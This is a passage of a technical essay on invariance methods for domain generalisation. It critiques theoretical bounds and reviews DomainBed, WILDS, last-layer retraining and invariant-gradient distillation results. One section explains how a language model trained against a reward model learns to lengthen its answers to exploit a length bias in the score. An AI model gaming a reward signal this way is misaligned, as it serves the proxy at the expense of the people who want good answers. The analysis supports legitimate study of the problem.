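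The bound can't hold in general. Suppose the label equals a binary input in one domain and its opposite in another. The best classifier for each domain makes no errors, while any single classifier is wrong about half the time on average across the two domains, however many examples there are. The proof assumes the pooled classifier fits the domains at least as well as separately trained classifiers do, but the separately trained classifiers fit at least as well as the pooled one. If all domains share the same best classifier, the gap can't be positive and the bound adds nothing.

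A companion paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), claims that a sufficiently strong complexity penalty guarantees generalisation from small samples. Its central inequality fails in a simple case with 100 domains, 100 examples in each, and a fixed classifier that is wrong at random half the time. Replacing one domain changes the average error by at most 0.01. The inequality then implies that, with 95% probability, the true error exceeds the measured error by no more than about 0.0001. But the measured error here is equivalent to the average of 10,000 coin tosses, which has a standard deviation of 0.005, so the true error exceeds it by more than 0.0001 nearly half the time.

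Both papers' bounds also include a term for the distance between the training and test distributions, and more training data doesn't reduce this term. For large shifts, it exceeds the largest possible loss. So even if the other steps were correct, the bounds would guarantee nothing under a strong shift in style, and therefore they don't show how much data invariance-based methods need.

### The search can be computationally hard

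Suppose that we know the required averages exactly and there are enough environments. Finding an invariant predictor may still take too long. For linear models and the squared loss, weights $v$ satisfy the condition in environment $e$ if

$$
v^\top E\big[X^eX^{e\top}\big]\,v = v^\top E\big[X^eY^e\big].
$$

We can choose environments that turn these equations into a well-known hard problem. In a baseline environment, the $d$ inputs are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1 and covariance 1 with $Y$. The condition is then $\sum_j v_j^2 = \sum_j v_j$. For each input $i$, we add an environment in which its variance and its covariance with $Y$ are both 2 and nothing else changes. Subtracting the baseline equation from the new environment's equation leaves $v_i^2 = v_i$, so every weight must be 0 or 1.

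Now take any list of whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_d$, positive and negative. In one last environment, return all the variances to 1 and let input $i$ have covariance $1 + a_i$ with $Y$. Subtracting the baseline equation gives

$$
a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + \dots + a_dv_d = 0 .
$$

A nonzero invariant predictor therefore exists only if some subset of the numbers adds up to zero. For the list 3, 5, $-8$ and 7, for example, the predictor $X_1 + X_2 + X_3$ is invariant. Deciding whether such a subset exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the input.

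This worst case uses $d+2$ environments designed for the purpose, so it doesn't imply that ordinary datasets are as hard. Training neural networks is also hard in the worst case, but gradient descent often works anyway. When there are few inputs, an exhaustive search such as invariant causal prediction is still possible.

Another option is anchor regression, which gives up exact invariance. Its protection is more limited, but fitting it only requires minimising a convex quadratic function, which is fast even with many inputs.

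## Do invariance-based estimators beat pooled training on real data?

In the largest comparisons on real datasets, invariance-based estimators did about as well as, or worse than, carefully tuned pooled training. But most of those datasets don't contain the kind of shift the estimators are meant to handle, in which a spurious correlation reverses.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of datasets and code for comparing methods under equal conditions. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, so nobody could tell which method was better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also helped invent IRM. The first version of their paper compared nine methods, and the published version (2021) compared fourteen.

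DomainBed contains Coloured MNIST, Rotated MNIST and five collections of more realistic images. In PACS, one domain is photographs and another is cartoons. In Terra Incognita, each domain is a location of the camera traps that Beery and colleagues used. For each dataset, DomainBed trains on all domains but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every domain. Each method is trained with 20 random settings per test domain, and the whole study is run three times, for a total of 58,000 trained models. On the realistic images, every method starts from the same pretrained network, ResNet-50, and uses the same data augmentation.

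With settings chosen on held-out examples from the training domains, pooled training averaged 66.6% accuracy over the seven datasets, compared with 65.4% for IRM, 65.6% for V-REx and 64.8% for group DRO. CORAL, a form of feature matching that penalises differences between domains in feature means and covariances, did best at 67.5%.

The published paper claims that no method beats pooled training by more than one point under any tuning rule, but in its own results CORAL is 1.8 points ahead when the tuning leaves out one training domain at a time. However, the paper also reports that no improvement over pooled training was statistically significant.

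A larger network helped more than any of the methods. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised the average accuracy of pooled training by 3.7 points, according to the paper. That average includes the two MNIST datasets, where the network stayed the same, so the gain on the other five is about 5 points, compared with CORAL's lead of 1.3.

The next table shows accuracy on Coloured MNIST and, separately, on the five realistic collections, both with settings chosen on the training domains and with settings chosen on the test domain. It omits Rotated MNIST, where nearly every method scored about 98%.

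| Method | Coloured MNIST, tuned on training domains | Coloured MNIST, tuned on test domain | Five realistic datasets, tuned on training domains | Five realistic datasets, tuned on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 51.5% | 57.8% | 63.3% | 65.0% |
| IRM | 52.0% | 67.7% | 61.6% | 60.6% |
| V-REx | 51.8% | 67.0% | 61.9% | 62.5% |
| Group DRO | 52.1% | 61.1% | 60.7% | 63.3% |
| CORAL | 51.5% | 58.6% | 64.6% | 65.6% |

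IRM's deficit on the realistic images comes mostly from DomainNet, where IRM reached 33.9% accuracy and pooled training reached 40.9%. On the other four datasets, IRM averaged 68.5%, V-REx 69.0% and pooled training 68.9%, so the three methods performed almost equally well.

IRM does worse on the realistic images when we choose its settings on the test domain, with its accuracy on DomainNet falling to 28.0%. The likely reason is that this tuning rule uses only the final state of each training run, while the other rules allow early stopping.

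### Choosing the penalty without data from the new domain

On Coloured MNIST, IRM beats pooled training by 10 points when we tune on the test domain, but has no real advantage otherwise. We have to choose the weight $\lambda$ of an invariance penalty, and the obvious ways of choosing it tend to select $\lambda = 0$, which is pooled training.

In the original version of the task, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, but it is right only 10% of the time in the test environment. Anyone who picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out training images therefore picks one that relies on colour, even if they train on one environment and validate on the other.

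Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe the assumptions behind each rule for choosing a method's settings. Validation on the training domains assumes that the test data follow a similar distribution, which people who use IRM want to avoid assuming. Leaving out one domain at a time assumes that training and test domains are random draws from the same population, and that the aim is good average accuracy over that population. Tuning on the test domain requires labelled data from it, so they treat the result as a diagnostic rather than a valid way to compare methods. They conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

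Validating on a left-out training domain can even select useless models. With this rule, pooled training had an accuracy of 36.7% on DomainBed's Coloured MNIST, which is worse than guessing. DomainBed uses each of the three environments as the test domain in turn. When the reversed environment is one of the two training domains, colour mostly agrees with the label in one domain and mostly disagrees in the other. The rule trains on one and validates on the other, so a model that has learned the colours does worse in validation than one that has learned nothing, and the rule selects settings that prevent learning. If the model ends up guessing in both such cases and follows colour in the third, the average accuracy is $(50 + 50 + 10)/3 \approx 36.7\%$, which matches the reported figure.

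Pooled training's average of 51.5% in the table has a similar explanation. When the training data include the reversed environment, the colours largely cancel out and pooled training can use shape, as the greyscale network did with an accuracy of 73%. Pooled training fails only when the reversed environment is held out, and its accuracy there is 10%. The average of 73%, 73% and 10% is 52%.

The choice of tuning rule also affects pooled training on photographs. On the camera-trap images in DomainBed, pooled training reached 41.4% accuracy with settings chosen by leaving out domains, 46.1% with settings chosen on the training domains and 53.0% with settings chosen on the test domain. When settings were chosen on the training domains, pooled training, IRM and V-REx differed in accuracy by at most 1.5 points, so the tuning rule mattered much more than the choice among these methods.

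### WILDS

DomainBed has few domains, and they often differ greatly from each other. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in each field to choose the ten datasets in *WILDS*, which have shifts that occur in practice. Most of these datasets have many more domains than those in DomainBed, for example 323 camera traps or 2,586 product reviewers.

Each dataset also has a validation set with its own shift. In the wildlife data, the training, validation and test photographs come from three separate sets of cameras, so we can tune $\lambda$ on unfamiliar cameras without using the test cameras. This removes much of the difficulty with DomainBed. Koh and colleagues used these validation sets for every method.

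The table shows five of the ten datasets. The first row uses an F1 score, which accounts for both missed animals and false identifications and weights every species equally. The other rows report accuracy.

| Task | Shift | Pooled, without shift | Pooled | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species in camera-trap photographs | new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 32.8 |
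| Tumours in tissue slides | new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 | 59.5 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | new laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 23.0 | 28.4 |
| Land use in satellite images | later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.0 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| Toxicity of online comments | worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 | 65.6 |

Pooled training lost accuracy under the shift on all ten datasets. But it did better than IRM on eight of the nine datasets where Koh and colleagues tested both, and better than group DRO on nine of ten. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. On the tumour data, for instance, the standard deviation across runs was 6 to 8 points for every method.

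The exception is the toxic comments dataset, where the worst subgroup is a small minority of the training examples. Group DRO gives this minority more weight. The versions of IRM and CORAL in this experiment sampled minority examples more often, and Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of both methods to this sampling. All the test groups appear in the training data, so the shift only changes the mix of known groups. Reweighting is enough to handle such a shift, and the result is therefore not evidence that an invariance penalty helps.

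With a small enough penalty, IRM is nearly the same as pooled training, so a thorough search over $\lambda$ should have prevented its losses of 16 and 22 points in two of the rows. Perhaps the search didn't include small enough penalties, or the way IRM draws its batches did harm. These scores are better evidence of how difficult IRM is to use than of the best it could achieve.

IRM did much worse than pooled training on the wildlife data even though they include hundreds of cameras, which counts against the proposed explanation that IRM fails because there are too few environments. Having more environments can also cause a different problem if each one is small. The molecule dataset contains 437,929 examples from 120,084 molecular scaffolds, an average of fewer than four per scaffold. If each scaffold were an environment, computing the IRMv1 penalty would require estimating a slope from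 about four molecules.

### What a loss of accuracy tells us

A model's accuracy may drop because it relied on a nuisance feature or because the new images are harder. Where possible, Koh and colleagues distinguished these explanations by training a second model on a mixture that included the test domains and comparing it with the original on the same test examples. On the cell images, the second model scored 39.8% and the original 29.9%, so the new batches aren't too hard for this kind of model.

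However, the second model may do better because it uses features that are useful only in those batches. For example, cells in one batch might look darker, and darkness there might indicate a particular genetic change. A model trained on that batch can use this. The comparison therefore shows that data from the new domain help, but not that a predictor could do equally well without them.

The ten datasets also don't show how common harmful shifts are, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets in which accuracy drops substantially. They describe five others that they left out because the drop was too small, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different places and sentiment prediction for restaurant and business reviews by different users. These examples show that pooled training can lose little accuracy under a real change of domain.

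Both benchmarks used older networks such as ResNet-50 and DistilBERT, a small language model, while people today start from much larger pretrained models. But later work hasn't clearly reversed the result. In 2025, Yoshida and Slavakis found no clear difference between their improved penalty and IRMv1 on two of DomainBed's image collections, and in 2026 Lopez-Paz still described the evidence for IRM over ERM as limited.

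### Do these benchmarks test the right shift?

A defender of invariance can object that most of these datasets contain no spurious correlation that reverses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves point out that, except in Coloured MNIST, the domains in DomainBed change what the images look like but probably not how an image determines its label. For example, a dog is labelled "dog" whether it is drawn or photographed. This is close to covariate shift, where Ahuja and colleagues found that IRM has no clear advantage over pooled training if the domains overlap.

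DomainBed's results fit this objection. When tuning isn't an obstacle, IRM and V-REx do much better than pooled training on the one dataset with a reversed correlation, but no better on average on the others. Averaging over seven datasets hides this difference.

Testing the methods where the correlation only weakens isn't enough either. As in Li's model with two clues, a model that uses the background can lose accuracy in a new country and still do better than one that uses shape. A benchmark of such countries would correctly favour pooled training, but it wouldn't show what happens when the correlation reverses.

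A simple way to look for this problem is to train many models and compare their accuracy before and after the shift. If the models that do best on familiar data also do best on the new data, then whatever they use to gain accuracy is still useful, and the test gives no reason to remove it. DomainBed shows some signs of this pattern. The published paper suggests that better accuracy on familiar data is a dominant reason for better accuracy on new domains, and that a pretrained network's original accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the main influence.

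But the objection also means that invariance is useful in fewer cases. If ordinary changes of hospital, camera or year rarely reverse a correlation, most users are better off with pooled training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that some shifts are easier to handle by labeling new data. For example, someone who wants to classify cartoons can collect and label a small set of them.

Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested a more direct version of the idea in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They used 16 tabular prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the variables that causally influence the outcome, then trained some models on these variables alone and others on all the variables. The models trained on all the variables were more accurate in every task, both in the training domain and in the new one. The causal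 models also lost at least as much accuracy between domains.

People chose the causal variables for this result, so no penalty had to find them, which is the main difficulty with IRM. The result is therefore evidence that the non-causal variables in these tasks stayed useful after the shift. As in the regression example with an instrument, using all the variables is better until the shift becomes large, and the shifts in the 16 tasks seem to be below that threshold. The causal models would also be at a disadvantage if some causes were missing from the tables, as is common in social data.

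Some real data contain larger shifts, and methods that only partly enforce invariance helped there, as in the intensive-care and gene experiments described earlier.

### Measuring invariance instead of accuracy

If test accuracy depends so much on the dataset, we might instead measure a representation's invariance directly. *CRIC* (Tang and Liu, 2024) proposes a score that tests whether the relationship between features and labels in one environment correctly predicts the average label in another.

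For environments $e$ and $e'$, let $\rho$ be the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an input is in $e$ than in $e'$. Weighting the examples from $e'$ by $\rho$ makes their inputs look like those from $e$. The score uses

$$
q_\Phi(e,e') = E_{e'}\Big[\rho(X)\,E_{e'}\big[Y\mid\Phi(X)\big]\Big],
$$

which is the average label we would predict for $e$ from the relationship in $e'$. The true average label in $e$ is $q_\Phi(e,e)$. If the representation is invariant, the two are equal. The score adds up the squared differences over all pairs of environments and divides by the same sum for the unchanged input:

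$$
Q_\Phi = \frac{\sum_{e,e'}\big(q_\Phi(e,e') - q_\Phi(e,e)\big)^2}{\sum_{e,e'}\big(q_{\mathrm{id}}(e,e') - q_{\mathrm{id}}(e,e)\big)^2}.
$$

Pooled training counts as using the unchanged input, so it always scores 1. Lower scores are better, but a representation that gives every input the same value scores 0. Tang and Liu therefore say that the score has to be balanced against predictive performance.

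A representation that isn't invariant can also get a low score, because the score compares only average labels. In the example with cows in two countries, an animal on a green background is a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. On a sandy background, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Half of the pictures in each country have a green background. If we apply the second country's probabilities to the first, we predict that $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 50\%$ of the animals are cows, which is correct because the errors on green and sandy pictures cancel. The sum of squared differences for the background is therefore zero.

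The estimate that Tang and Liu suggest has a more serious problem. It replaces the environment's own conditional average with the prediction $f(X)$ of one trained model, and then compares the weighted average of $f$ in $e'$ with the plain average of $f$ in $e$. But for any function $f$, if the two environments overlap and $\rho$ is exact,

$$
E_{e'}\big[\rho(X) f(X)\big] = E_e\big[f(X)\big].
$$

With unlimited data, the difference is zero whether or not the model is invariant. In practice, the estimate would reflect sampling error, errors in $\rho$ and a lack of overlap between the environments. Comparing actual labels with predictions within each range of predicted values, separately for each environment, does detect the changing role of the background.

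### Retraining only the last layer

Invariance penalties are meant to change the representation that pooled training learns. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a much simpler remedy that keeps it. They train a network on all the data and freeze every layer except the last. They then fit a new last layer to a small dataset in which the nuisance feature doesn't predict the label, for example one with as many cows as camels on both grass and sand. This takes very little computation because the last layer is a linear classifier. They found that this method can match or beat more complicated ones on benchmarks with spurious correlations.

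If retraining the last layer on balanced data works, the pooled network's hidden layers must already have contained the core features, and the error was in how the last layer weighted them. The earlier regression, with a core feature $C = Y + U$ and a style feature $S = 2Y + V$, illustrates this. Pooled training puts weight 0.17 on $C$ and 0.33 on $S$. If the representation keeps the two features separate, and $S$ has the same variance in the balanced data but no link to the label, retraining puts weight 0.5 on $C$ and zero on $S$. This is the best rule that doesn't use style, and its loss is 0.5.

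Now suppose the network has merged the features into the single number $0.17C + 0.33S$. The new last layer can only rescale this number, so its lowest possible loss on the balanced data is 0.95, barely better than the loss of 1 from always predicting 0. Retraining the last layer therefore also tests whether the failure is in the last layer or in the features it receives.

Results described earlier support the view that large pretrained networks often keep the features separate. Bai and colleagues greatly improved accuracy on the worst subgroup of UrbanCars by changing only a linear classifier on top of CLIP's features, so those features must have contained information about the car itself.

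Shah and colleagues' experiment with digits above vehicles seems to show the opposite, since shuffling the vehicles didn't change the networks' performance. But it measured only the final predictions. Performance would also stay the same if the second-to-last layer could tell cars from trucks but the last layer gave the vehicles no weight.

Retraining the last layer is ordinary ERM on different data, so its success isn't evidence for IRM or V-REx. Like group DRO with subgroups, it requires someone to identify the nuisance feature first, but it needs fewer examples labeled with that feature because a linear classifier has far fewer parameters than the whole network.

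### Reward models and the length of an answer

Language models offer a case where strong shifts are likely. Developers often train a reward model, which gives a score to each answer, on pairs of answers where a person has marked the better one. They then train a language model to write answers with high scores. The usual reward model is a logistic regression on the difference between two scores:

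$$
P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r(B) - r(A)\big)}.
$$

This is pooled training on all the comparisons, so the reward model uses whatever predicts people's choices, including the length of the answer.

Suppose that one answer in each pair is 100 words longer, that people prefer the longer answer 60% of the time, and that a quality measure agrees with their choice 75% of the time. If the two clues err independently, logistic regression gives an advantage of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ to the better answer and $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ to the longer one. Length never outweighs quality in the training pairs, so an ordinary test on similar pairs would not reveal a problem.

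But the language model's answers don't come from the same distribution as the training pairs. If the score is linear in length, 300 extra words add about 1.22 to it, which is more than the difference between a good and a bad answer. Adding words is easy, so training for a high score makes the answers longer. This shift comes from optimising against the score, as with the drivers who choose a car colour to lower their premium. A small weight on a nuisance feature matters more here than in the image benchmarks, where nobody is trying to exploit it.

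The methods for images also apply here, with the same limits. Reweighting the comparisons so that the longer answer wins half the time removes the advantage of length in this example. A penalty like CoRe's would push the scores of an answer and a padded copy of it toward equality. If we treat groups of comparisons, such as different kinds of question, as environments, IRM can detect the problem only if the preference for length differs between groups. If people prefer longer answers 60% of the time in every group, IRM does not penalize the use of length.

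Someone also has to decide whether length is a nuisance, just as someone has to decide whether grey is part of being an elephant. A complete proof needs more words than an incomplete one, so a reward model that ignores everything correlated with length might penalise completeness.

### Invariant gradients in reasoning models

Cheng et al. (2026) apply invariance to distillation, in which a small language model learns from the written reasoning of a larger one. Ordinary distillation may teach the small model to solve a problem about money but leave it unable to do the same calculation for a dose of medicine.

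GPT-4.5 reduced each problem to its logical structure and rewrote it as a mathematical, a medical, a legal and a scientific problem. Quality checks left 39,000 sets of four versions, and 80% of them were used for training. Each set resembles a group in CoRe, and the four subject areas serve as environments.

The method, invariant gradient alignment, compares the gradients from the four versions. For each parameter, it computes their average $\bar g$ and variance $V$, and reduces the training step where the versions disagree:

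$$
g = \bar g\,\exp(-\tau V), \qquad \tau = 0.5.
$$

If the four gradients are all 1, the variance is zero and the step stays at 1. If they are 3, $-1$, 3 and $-1$, the average is also 1, but the variance is 4 and the step shrinks to 0.14.

The small model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, already old in 2026. The table shows its accuracy on the shifted test sets of three reasoning benchmarks. The training data for ARB, a benchmark of graduate-level problems, leave out the law and biology questions.

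| Training method | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled baseline | 65.1% | 61.2% | 70.3% |
| IRM | 69.1% | 64.3% | 72.7% |
| V-REx | 69.8% | 64.9% | 73.1% |
| Invariant gradients | 79.4% | 74.8% | 82.1% |
| Same, with problems from a single subject area | 65.8% | 61.9% | 70.9% |
| Same, with four subject areas but plain averaging | 75.1% | 70.4% | 78.4% |

The full method is 12 to 14 points ahead of the pooled baseline. The last row, which omits the factor $\exp(-\tau V)$, is also a kind of pooled training, because it averages the gradients over the four versions, as ERM does on data with equal numbers of examples from each subject. This ablation already achieves most of the improvement and beats IRM and V-REx on all three benchmarks. Reducing the conflicting gradients adds about 4 more points.

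Cheng et al. say that their pooled baseline used the same rewritten problems, but they don't explain why it is 8 to 10 points below plain averaging. The baseline's results are within a point of those from a single subject area, as if the additional subjects had made no difference. Until this gap is explained, the larger figure isn't a reliable estimate of what invariance adds. The safer conclusion is that varied data help a great deal and the invariance step may help a little more.

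Another concern is that the formula's effect depends on the size of the gradients. If the four gradients in the example were a hundred times smaller, the variance would be 0.0004 and the factor 0.9998, so the method would hardly differ from plain averaging. Gradients for single parameters of a large model are often very small and usually shrink during training, and the formula doesn't adjust for this.

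The shift in ARB is also not entirely new to the model. The training data leave out ARB's questions on law and biology, but every training set includes a legal and a medical problem. The results therefore provide little evidence about performance on a subject that is absent from all the training data.

In one control experiment, they divided the individual problems at random between training and test data, so versions of one problem could appear in both. Accuracy on ARB rose to 89.2%, above the 88.7% of GPT-4.5, which had written the training examples. The small model had presumably recognised solutions from training. Anyone who tests models on grouped data therefore has to keep each group on one side of the split, whether it consists of versions of one problem or photographs of one cow.
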